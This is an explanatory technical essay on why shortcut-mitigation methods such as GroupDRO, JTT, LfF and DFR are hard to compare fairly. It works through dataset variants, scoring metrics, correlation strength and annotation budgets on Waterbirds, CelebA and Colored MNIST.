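# Comparing shortcut mitigation methods fairly: why it is hard, and what a shared evaluation protocol would need to fix

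## What a shortcut is and how mitigation methods are compared

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but stops predicting it once the data change. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the example of neural networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays, which relied on metal tokens that appeared in the images and differed between hospitals. Such a network can do well on new patients from the same hospitals and badly on patients from other hospitals.

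Researchers have proposed dozens of mitigation methods, which are procedures for reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut. They have also proposed detection methods, which are used to find out whether a shortcut exists or which examples contain it. Choosing a method for a dataset that may contain a shortcut depends on comparisons between methods that different groups published years apart.

Inconsistent terminology is itself a problem. Different authors call the same phenomenon a shortcut, a spurious correlation, a confounder or a Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, offers a definition that covers all four. In a task that maps input features to a target, only some features matter for solving the task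 in the intended way. Any correlation between one of the other features and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

Strictly, the correlation is in the data and the shortcut is in the model. Most papers use the two terms interchangeably, which is usually harmless, but a dataset can contain a correlation that a model is unable to use as a shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the example of a network that processes images only in greyscale, which cannot exploit a correlation between colour and label, however strong.

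### The Waterbirds example

The most familiar test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The background is the spurious attribute, the property that carries the shortcut. The 95% is the correlation strength, which is how closely the spurious attribute follows the label.

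A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives the number of training images in each. The last column, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), gives the test accuracy on each group for a network trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
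|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

The bottom two rows are the minority groups: rare in training, and with a background that points to the wrong label. (The counts need some care. Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers in an order that would make 3,498 the count of waterbirds on water. That cannot be right, since Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and Liu and colleagues put waterbirds at 23% of the training images.)

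"Ordinary training" here means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which is the baseline in almost every comparison. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all n training examples:

ERM: minimise over θ the quantity (1/n) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the terms in the sum. A model that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%.

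A large network can do better than that on its training data. With standard settings, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning anything from them that applied to new birds.

### Three ways to score the same model

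Write acc(g) for the share of test examples in group g that the model classifies correctly, m for the number of groups, and n(g) for the number of training examples in group g. Three summary scores are in common use:

- worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups g
- mean group accuracy = (1/m) · Σ acc(g)
- average accuracy, with training weights = Σ (n(g)/n) · acc(g)

Liu and colleagues define the first in terms of errors, as the maximum error rate over groups, which amounts to the same thing.

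For the network in the table, the worst-group accuracy is 72.6% and the mean group accuracy is 85.4%. The weighted average is 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 = 97.3%, exactly the average that Liu and colleagues report. This average is high even though the network gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong, because the two groups where it fails make up only 5% of the weight. The gap is wider for the imaginary model that uses only the background, which has a weighted average of 95%, a mean group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

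Sagawa and colleagues used the training weights because of how they built the test set. They spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure, then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions to get an average. The 97.3% therefore describes a hypothetical test set with the same skew as the training set. Counting correct answers on the actual test images would give between 84% and 87%. Despite its name, the "Mean" column in the results of Kirichenko and colleagues is also the training-weighted average, not the equal-weight one.

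The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On Waterbirds, the mitigation method that Liu and colleagues propose reaches 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, 14 points above ERM, but its weighted average accuracy is 93.3%, four points below ERM. Worst-group accuracy has become the main score because it reveals reliance on the background, which the weighted average mostly hides.

### The methods and datasets that recur

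The simplest remedy is reweighting: multiply the loss on each training example by the inverse of its group's frequency. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, goes after the worst group directly:

GroupDRO: minimise over θ the maximum over g of (1/n(g)) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summing over the examples i in group g

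GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it while the loss on that group is high. Reweighting fixes the weights in advance, which can work poorly when some groups are easier to fit than others. On the language dataset MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with reweighting, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with GroupDRO.

Other methods try to infer which training examples go against the shortcut. JTT ("just train twice"), from Liu and colleagues, trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated many times. LfF, which Nam and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning from Failure*, trains two networks side by side. A loss function biases the first towards whatever is easy to learn, and the second gives extra weight to the examples on which the first does poorly.

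DFR (deep feature reweighting), from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps most of an ERM-trained network but replaces the final layer with one fitted on a small set of data in which all groups are equally large. They reason that a network trained on Waterbirds learns about the birds as well as the backgrounds, but relies too much on the backgrounds. Their evidence for this is fairly good. An ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds images scored 93.7% when the test images showed the birds on a plain grey background.

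Explanation-based correction computes an explanation of the model's output, such as a heatmap of the pixels that influenced it most, and penalizes the model during training when the explanation falls on the shortcut. Mitigation methods also differ in the annotations they need, from a group label on every training image to a hand-drawn mask over the shortcut.

Besides Waterbirds, four datasets come up again and again:

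- CelebA hair colour: photographs of celebrities, with blond or not blond as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are far more common in contradictions.
- CivilComments: online comments, toxic or not, where the label correlates with mentions of demographic identities such as "Muslim" or "female". The usual evaluation takes the worst of 16 overlapping groups.
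- Colored MNIST: images of handwritten digits, with an artificial colour that tracks the label.

### The usual comparison

Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. For shortcuts, the metric is typically worst-group accuracy on the test set. In nearly every study, researchers train a backbone (a network, almost always pretrained) with their method under a range of hyperparameter settings. They then use a score on validation data to choose a setting and a final checkpoint. This step is called model selection. Finally, they report the test score in a table next to scores for other methods.

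Many of those other scores come from another group's paper. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies for GroupDRO of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues (2021) and Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give the same three figures in their main tables, with the same weighted averages. The JTT results in the 2022 table also match the 2021 originals to the decimal on all four datasets. New training runs would be unlikely to match this closely, so the repeated figures were almost certainly copied.

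Copying a published number is legitimate and saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that the surrounding conditions have not changed. All three papers also report ERM, so its results can be used as a quick check on that assumption. The worst-group accuracy of ERM is nearly the same across the papers on CelebA (47.8%, 47.2%, 46.9%) and stays within two points on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it rises from 63.7% in 2019 to 72.6% in 2021 and 74.9% in 2022, although all three papers used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. GroupDRO's Waterbirds result is 27.7 points above the ERM baseline in its own paper but only 16.5 points above the 2022 baseline, so more than a third of the apparent gain depends on which baseline is used.

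After sorting several dozen mitigation methods into a taxonomy, Steinmann and colleagues argued in December 2024 that researchers often worked in isolation, because the research grew up under different names, and rarely tested a new method against the methods most similar to it. The methods also make slightly different assumptions about the data, the nature of the shortcut and what is known about it. Few datasets exist, and many studies use them in slightly different ways, with varying annotations and correlation strengths, and seldom run comparisons in comparable settings. Steinmann and colleagues write that this makes it "notoriously difficult to compare methods fairly and effectively", and they ask for unified evaluation protocols.

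This is the judgement of people who had read a great deal of the literature, and they don't count how many papers fall short. "Few" refers to the datasets people use, since their own overview lists nearly thirty with explicit spurious correlations. Liu and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, test on the same four. "Seldom" also allows for exceptions such as SubpopBench, a project in which Yang and colleagues evaluated 22 methods across a common set of benchmarks in 2023. Bell and colleagues build on that project.

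The choice of dataset can favor one method over another. According to the survey, if every example contains the shortcut, GroupDRO can never repair the model because there is no group without the shortcut. The same dataset would be an easy case for explanation-based correction.

### What can differ between two numbers

Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for GroupDRO. To credit the 1.5-point difference to DFR, we would want matched settings, in which everything except the method is the same. That means checking at least the following.

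1. The data. Both results carry the name Waterbirds, but the name alone does not fix the images, the split or the correlation strength.
2. The annotation. GroupDRO had a group label for all 4,795 training images. DFR used none of those, but fitted its final layer on validation images with group labels.
3. Model selection. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths, stopping points and an adjustment for group size. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned a single regularisation strength, on half of the validation set.
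4. The backbone and the computing budget. Here the two are close, at least in the choice of a pretrained ResNet-50.
5. The score and its uncertainty. Both figures are worst-group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues attached a standard deviation of 1.1 points to theirs, which reflects the limited number of test images in the group, and the 2022 table leaves it out. The ±0.2 printed beside DFR measures something else, the spread over five training runs. With 1.1 points of sampling noise on the GroupDRO figure alone, a lead of 1.5 would be thin evidence even if everything else on the list matched.

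## The same dataset name can mean different data

The name Colored MNIST refers to at least two tasks. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, noted that some papers sort the coloured digits into two classes and others into ten. The two versions also differ in their label noise, in how strongly colour correlates with the label, and in the make-up of the test set.

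*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two-class version along with the training method of the same name (IRM). Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, and each image is coloured red or green based on its label after flipping. Colour matches that label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. IRM relies on the difference between the two training sets to identify colour as unreliable.

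Since a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, a model that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. Colour alone gives the right answer for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. ERM scored 87.4% on the training set and 17.1% on the test set. IRM scored 66.9% on the test set, and a network given only greyscale images scored 73.0%.

In the version Nam and colleagues used, the label is the digit itself, with no deliberate noise. They pair each digit with one of ten random colours, give that colour to between 95% and 99.5% of the digit's training images, and give the rest one of the other nine colours. The test set contains every combination of digit and colour equally often. When 99% of the training images had their digit's paired colour, their method LfF scored 74.0%. That would be almost the best possible result on the two-class task, but here it is 22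 points below the 96.4% that ordinary training achieves when colour and digit are unrelated.

Shrestha and colleagues added a related dataset, Biased MNIST, because Colored MNIST has only one shortcut. Each image is a three-by-three grid with the digit in one cell. Seven cues are correlated with the digit: background colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of the texture. Each cue has ten possible values, one for each digit. It takes the matching value with probability p_bias, usually 0.7 in training, and otherwise takes one of the other nine at random. If the cues vary independently, all seven match the digit in only 0.7⁷, or 8%, of the training images.

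| | Two-class Colored MNIST | Ten-class Colored MNIST | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0–4 or 5–9 | The digit | The digit |
| Flipped labels | 25% | None | None |
| Shortcuts | One, with two values | One, with ten values | Seven, with ten values each |
| Agreement with the label in training | 80% and 90% | 95% to 99.5% | 70% for each cue |
| Agreement with the label in the test set | 10% | 10% | 10% |
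| Best score without the shortcut, in principle | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The meaning of the 10% in the test row depends on the number of colours. With ten colours, chance produces 10%, so the test set has no correlation. With two colours, chance produces 50%, so 10% is a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

The two-class version also differs between papers. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses even and odd digits as the two classes, and colours the digit in one variant and the background in another. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds variants that change the causal link between colour and label, including one in which colour only affects which images enter the dataset. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports using the "exact same environment" as Arjovsky and colleagues and lists 60,000 training images, but the description of the same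 setup in *Fishr* (2021) implies 50,000.

In the first training set, a green digit has a 90% chance of having the noisy label for 5 to 9. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, the chance that the digit itself is in that range is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. *Fishr* gives the 90% figure for the digit itself.

The ten-class version has a similar problem, visible in the ERM baseline. In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments of Nam and colleagues at the same four strengths, with the same small network, optimiser and learning rate. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs in which each class goes with a type of image damage such as fog or snow, the two papers' ERM scores agree to within two points. On Colored MNIST, Zhao and colleagues' ERM score is 8 to 11 points higher at every strength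 (for example, 60.7% against 50.3% at the 99% setting). They trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, which may explain part of the gap. The rest could come from the colours, which Nam and colleagues drew at random. The gap is larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

### CelebA with different targets and different images

CelebA labels every face with 40 attributes, so researchers can choose both the target and the shortcut. The usual target is hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. Nam and colleagues also used heavy makeup as a target, again with gender as the shortcut. Their method, LfF, raised mean group accuracy over ERM by 14.0 points for hair colour but only 4.2 points for makeup. Their "test" results also come from CelebA's official validation images, so even their hair-colour results were measured on different faces from those in papers that use the official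 test set.

The images in the training set can change too. Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of blond and non-blond faces and set the agreement between hair colour and gender at 99%. In the ordinary training set, by contrast, Shrestha and colleagues report 5.7 times as many non-blond faces as blond ones, and about 50 times as many non-blond men as blond men. With 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images, that means roughly 23,000 blond women, 69,000 non-blond men and 69,000 non-blond women. The shortcut "women are blond and men are not" therefore gives the right answer for fewer than 60% of these images.

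Zhao and colleagues balanced the classes in Waterbirds but kept the background matched to the bird type in 95% of images. Each minority group therefore makes up 2.5% of their training data, compared with 1.2% for waterbirds on land in the original training set.

### Ways of stating correlation strength

Most papers give the agreement rate, the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the right label. Others give the share of conflicting examples, which is 100% minus the agreement rate. Both are easy to read, but their meaning depends on the number of classes, as the 10% test sets above show.

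Mutual information corrects for this. It measures how many bits the spurious attribute A reveals about the label Y:

I(Y; A) = Σ p(y, a) · log₂ [ p(y, a) / (p(y) · p(a)) ], summing over all groups

Suppose there are k equally common classes, k attribute values, an agreement rate q, and conflicts spread evenly over the other values. The formula then becomes

I = log₂ k − h(q) − (1 − q) · log₂(k − 1), where h(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

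When q = 90%, h(q) is 0.469. With two classes, I = 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, which is 53% of the 1-bit maximum. With ten classes, I = 3.322 − 0.469 − 0.317 = 2.54 bits, which is 76% of the 3.32-bit maximum. A 90% agreement rate is therefore a much stronger correlation in a ten-class task than in a two-class one.

Another common description of a dataset is the size of its smallest group, which specifies the data even less. The first two rows of the next table are dataset designs from a 2026 study in which Delzer and Bender tested methods for finding and correcting shortcuts. The group shares list the first label with each attribute value, then the second label with each attribute value. The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA follow from the group sizes above, and those for CelebA are approximate.

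| Data | Group shares (%) | Agreement rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in both classes | 49 / 1 / 1 / 49 | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| Shortcut in one class | 25 / 25 / 49 / 1 | 74% | 0.26 bits |
| Waterbirds | 73.0 / 3.8 / 1.2 / 22.0 | 95% | 0.54 bits |
| CelebA hair colour | 42 / 43 / 14 / 0.9 | Under 60% | Under 0.1 bits |

The smallest group is about 1% of the data in all four rows, but the mutual information between label and attribute varies by a factor of more than eight. In the second row, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, the attribute (split 74% to 26%) has 0.827 bits, and the four groups together have 1.571 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 0.827 − 1.571 ≈ 0.26 bits.

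Mutual information does not predict how much harm a shortcut does, though. ERM's worst-group accuracy is about 47% on CelebA and at least 60% on Waterbirds, although the attribute is far less informative about the label in CelebA. This is partly because some cues are easier to learn than others, as Nam and colleagues showed by training networks to recognise either the digit or the colour in the same kind of images. When digit and colour agreed in 99% of the training data, accuracy on the digit task was 50.3%, down from 96.4% with uncorrelated data. Accuracy on the colour task stayed at 100%, even though mutual information is symmetric and therefore the same for both tasks.

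How much a model uses a shortcut also depends on its architecture. In Biased MNIST, the digit's position has the same 70% agreement as the other cues, but the convolutional network barely used it. The accuracy gap between images where position agreed with the digit and those where it didn't was 2.2 to 8.7 points, depending on the method. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the network access to coordinates, the gap rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. How difficult a shortcut makes a task is therefore different from how strong the shortcut is, and Bell and colleagues try to measure that difficulty with a statistic called K.

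Steinmann and colleagues use three coarser categories in their list of datasets. A shortcut is perfect if it occurs in only one class and in every example of that class. It is semi-perfect if it occurs in only one class but not in every example of that class. A soft shortcut can be an imperfect guide even within a class. They list Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and Biased MNIST as soft.

The survey lists CelebA hair colour as a perfect shortcut. The entry refers to a resampled version of the dataset, in which the correlation between gender and hair colour is stronger in training and absent from the test set. "Perfect" would be correct for that version only if the resampling removed every blond man and every non-blond woman from the training data. In the usual version, the shortcut is soft by the survey's own definitions, because some men are blond and about half of the non-blond faces are women.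 A reader who applied the "perfect" label to the usual version would wrongly conclude that methods like GroupDRO cannot work on it, when GroupDRO reaches 88.9% there.

### When a group is empty

The three classes are still useful because they show which groups are missing. With two labels and a cue that is either present or absent, a perfect shortcut leaves two of the four groups empty, and a semi-perfect one leaves one empty. Mutual information can be similar whether or not a group is empty. Group shares of 25/25/50/0 give 0.31 bits, only slightly more than the 0.26 bits of 25/25/49/1, but only the second has examples in every group.

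For some methods, that last 1% determines whether they can run at all. GroupDRO needs an average loss for every group, and an empty group has none. Reweighting would have to divide by zero. DFR needs examples of the missing group at least in the held-out data used to train its final layer. JTT and LfF do not need group labels, but they cannot find training examples that go against the shortcut if none exist.

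Counterfactual methods create the missing examples, for instance by pasting a waterbird onto a forest background. This requires knowing the shortcut and being able to edit it. Explanation-based correction can work without these examples, because a person marks the region that the model should ignore, but the shortcut has to occupy a region of its own. In Colored MNIST, a mask could cover a coloured background, but if the digit itself is coloured, masking the colour would also mask the digit.

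How a method defines its groups also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained on versions of ten-class Colored MNIST with only 180, 60 and 30 conflicting images. Ten digits and ten colours make 90 minority groups, so with 30 conflicting images at least 60 groups are empty, and GroupDRO with a group for each combination could not use the empty ones. Their method, GA (gradient alignment), only divides the images into two pools, those whose colour fits the digit and those whose colour conflicts with it, and rebalances the pools' influence at every training step. Given the true division into pools, GA scored 68.0%, 60.0% and 53.9% as the number of conflicting images fell, while ERM scored 32.8%, 18.3% and 14.1%.

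Biased MNIST has the opposite problem, too many groups. Its seven cues have ten values each, which makes ten million possible combinations, but the dataset has only about 70,000 images. When Shrestha and colleagues increased the number of cues annotated for GroupDRO from one to all seven, its mean accuracy fell from 25.2% to 16.6%. ERM, which uses no annotations, scored 42.0%. GroupDRO probably got worse because, with all seven cues annotated, it was trying to minimise the loss on groups with one or two images each.

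### Does the ranking change with the strength?

Between 2020 and 2023, three research groups tested mitigation methods while varying the strength of the shortcut and little else. All three used small networks, so the exact strengths at which one method overtakes another may not be the same for large pretrained models.

The Biased MNIST results provide the least evidence about rankings. Shrestha and colleagues report that every method lost accuracy when they raised p_bias from 0.5 to 0.9, but that could happen whether or not the methods' ranking changed.

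Nam and colleagues tested ten-class Colored MNIST at four agreement rates, from 95% to 99.5%. LfF ranked first, GroupDRO second and REPAIR, a method that learns weights for the training examples, third at all four. But LfF's lead over GroupDRO at 95% was only 0.9 points, about the size of its variation between runs. HEX, a method that removes texture information, scored 7.2 points below ERM at 95% agreement and 6.0 points above it at 99.5%. Two papers that each tested only one of these rates would have reached opposite conclusions about whether HEX helps.

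Zhao and colleagues found larger changes when they compared ten methods that need no shortcut annotation, using the same network and training schedule for each. Several use ECS, a score that estimates which training images conflict with the shortcut. ECS+GA uses the score to form the two pools described above. ECS+ERew gives each image a fixed weight based on the output of a deliberately biased model, and ECS+PoE combines the outputs of a biased and a debiased model during training. The table gives mean group accuracy on the first of their two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

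| Method | 95% agreement | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | 30.4 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| LfF | 59.6 | 50.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 |
| ECS+ERew | 59.8 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| ECS+GA | 61.0 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 35.0 |
| ECS+PoE | 54.4 | 48.7 | 45.6 | 42.7 |

ECS+PoE rises from sixth of the ten methods at 95% to first at 99% and 99.5%, and ECS+ERew drops from second to sixth. These scores come from each run's best epoch, which favours unstable methods, but that choice does not explain the change. At the final epoch, ECS+PoE is still 6.8 points behind ECS+GA at 95% and 5.1 points ahead at 99.5%.

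The second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 differs only in the types of image damage. On this version, ECS+PoE stays in sixth place until 99% and reaches first only at 99.5%, where its 0.6-point lead over ECS+GA is well within the variation between runs. Its accuracy also rises from 36.8% to 42.4% when the number of conflicting images is halved. The correlation can't easily explain this rise, which suggests that some of the changes in these rankings come from unstable training.

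## Methods are given different amounts of labelling

Many results tables compare a method that had a group label for every training image with one that had none. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, all ten methods work without shortcut annotation. A supervision tier is a class of methods that use the same kind and amount of annotation, but authors draw the boundaries between tiers in different places. Shrestha and colleagues split methods by whether they use shortcut labels during training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses three tiers, and its middle tier contains both JTT, which uses group labels on validation images only to choose settings, and DFR, which trains on those images.

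### No group labels, or labels for tuning only

LfF needs no group labels to train its two networks, one biased and one debiased. Write p for the probability that the biased network gives to the correct label. Its loss is generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. For larger q, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, which gives more weight to examples the biased network already gets right. At q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.99 for an example with p = 0.99 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1.

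The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with a weight on each example:

W = CE(biased) / (CE(biased) + CE(debiased))

Suppose that for an image of a landbird on land, the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the debiased network gives it 80%. Then W = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.223) = 0.04. If the probabilities for a waterbird on land are 10% and 50%, then W = 2.303 / (2.303 + 0.693) = 0.77. The waterbird image therefore counts about 18 times as much as the landbird image.

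In place of shortcut labels, *Learning from Failure* (LfF) relies on the assumption that the network learns the shortcut before the real task, so the examples that are hard for it early in training are the ones that go against the shortcut. The paper supports this with loss curves for examples that follow the shortcut and examples that go against it. But it also cites earlier work showing that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. LfF would presumably give extra weight to those too, which would be a problem on the two-class Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong.

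JTT relies on a similar assumption. It trains a first model for T steps and puts the examples that model gets wrong into an error set E. It then trains the final model on a dataset that repeats each example in E λ times and includes every other example once.

The final objective is λ · Σ ℓ over the examples in E, plus Σ ℓ over the rest. If λ is 1, this is ordinary ERM. Group labels enter only in the choice of T, λ and the other settings, which Liu and colleagues based on worst-group error on the validation set. (Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, describes JTT as inferring groups and then running GroupDRO on them, which would be a different method.)

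Those few labels do more work than it might seem. Garg and colleagues calculate what share of an error set comes from minority groups, for a method of their own that also starts from a first model's errors. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let ε be the chance that the first model's prediction departs from the shortcut. Then:

minority share of E = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

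For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives minority groups a 72% share of the first model's errors, although they are only 5% of the data. If the first model follows the shortcut less closely, with ε = 0.2, the share falls to 17%. JTT therefore depends on stopping the first model's training at the right time, and the validation labels determine when that is.

### Group labels used in training

The layers that DFR keeps from the ERM model turn each image x into a list of features z(x). DFR fits the new final layer, with weights w, to these features on a group-balanced set B:

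DFR: minimise over w the sum of ℓ(w · z(x), y) over the examples in B, plus a regularisation penalty

The group labels determine which images go into B, where every group must be the same size as the smallest one, but they do not appear in this loss. Balancing removes the correlation between the backgrounds and the label but leaves the backgrounds in the images, although *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes B as a dataset "unaffected by spurious features".

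The source of these images matters a lot. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had only 800 training images for most of their datasets, so they took B from those, with eight images per group. The network had usually learned all 32 images already, so its loss on them was close to zero and DFR had almost nothing to correct. On Squares, a synthetic dataset where the brightness of the background is the shortcut, DFR raised mean group accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On Follicles, a medical dataset with 93 images per group in B, the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, and DFR raised mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that taking B from the training images probably made DFR less effective.

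GroupDRO uses group labels in its loss, so every training example needs one. An optional adjustment also uses the labels, to compensate for models usually generalising worse from small groups. It adds C/√n(g) to the loss of group g, where n(g) is the number of training examples in the group. On Waterbirds, this addition is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

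### Masks, concept labels and a judge

Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a form of explanation-based correction in which a person marks the irrelevant parts of an image. In a generic form, the objective is:

minimise over θ the sum over images i of [ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ · Σ M(i,d) · R(i,d)² ], where the inner sum runs over pixels d

R(i,d) measures how strongly pixel d influenced the output for image i. The annotation M(i,d) is 1 if the pixel is off limits and 0 otherwise. The annotator has to draw a region, which takes more effort than choosing a group.

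RR-ClArC, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, replaces the drawing with a direction inside the network. It needs a label q on a representative sample of images, equal to 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it is absent. In the variant that worked best for a related method, the direction v is the covariance between the activations a of some layer and q, divided by the variance of q. With only two values of q, this is just the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it. The images used to compute v should all have the same class label, or v will pick up the real task as well. Training then adds the penalty

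λ · (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

where f is the rest of the network and m sets a weight for each class. The penalty is large when moving the activations along v would change the output.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) requires a different kind of judgement. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, either a human expert or another model, judges which class the altered image belongs to. If the classifier's answer changes to "waterbird" but the teacher still labels the image "landbird", the alteration has probably changed the background. CFKD adds that image to the training data with the label "landbird" and discards images in which the bird itself changed. The classifier is then trained with ordinary ERM on the enlarged dataset. The teacher only has to recognise the birds, and nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance.

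Delzer and Bender say that CFKD does not rely on group labels at all, but the teacher in their experiments was a network they had trained on a version of the data with equally large groups. Building such a dataset requires either group labels or another source of data without the shortcut. The other methods did not have access to this dataset.

### What a label budget would count

The table shows how much annotation each method would need on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images and 1,199 validation images. The last two rows are projections. The CFKD figure assumes four altered versions of each training and validation image, the number Delzer and Bender generated for their own datasets.

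| Method | Annotation | Where it enters | Amount on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | None | Nowhere in training | 0 |
| JTT | Group labels on validation images | Choice of settings | 1,199 |
| DFR | Group labels on validation images | Choice of images for the final layer, and of settings | 1,199 |
| GroupDRO | Group labels on training and validation images | Training loss, and choice of settings | 5,994 |
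| Explanation penalty | Masks on training images | Penalty in the training loss | Up to 4,795 masks |
| CFKD | Judgements of altered images | Labels of the added images | 23,976 judgements |

JTT and DFR have the same number in the last column, but they use the validation set differently. In that set, as in the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so it contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the whole training set. DFR can train on some of these images, while JTT uses them only to choose between models. Part of DFR's advantage over JTT therefore comes from having more minority-group data to train on.

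A fair budget would also include labels that a method needs but does not train on. Delzer and Bender's version of DFR fitted its final layer on 32 images. But if a minority group makes up 1% of 800 images, someone has to check all 800 to be sure of finding its eight members, so counting only the 32 would understate the work by a factor of 25.

Even a single group label can require several decisions. For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues note that annotators must mark every demographic identity mentioned in a comment, and the usual evaluation uses eight identities. A mask, a group label and a judgement on an altered image are not equivalent units of labelling either. Annotator time would be a reasonable common measure, although it would leave out the expertise needed to recognise a shortcut in, say, a tissue sample. Data used to train an automated teacher should also count.

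Methods can be compared outside their usual tiers once the labelling budget is fixed. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts groups, then runs GroupDRO on the predictions. This allows GroupDRO to be included in a comparison where only the validation images have labels. Nguyen tested his own method both with training labels and with validation labels alone. If more papers did this, readers could see how much each method gains from extra annotation.

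### Separating the method from the labels

GroupDRO uses five times as many labels as JTT on Waterbirds, so if it scores higher, the difference might come from the objective, the labels, or both. Liu and colleagues therefore call GroupDRO an "oracle" that gives an upper bound on what methods without training group labels can be expected to achieve. By that standard JTT did well, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO across four datasets.

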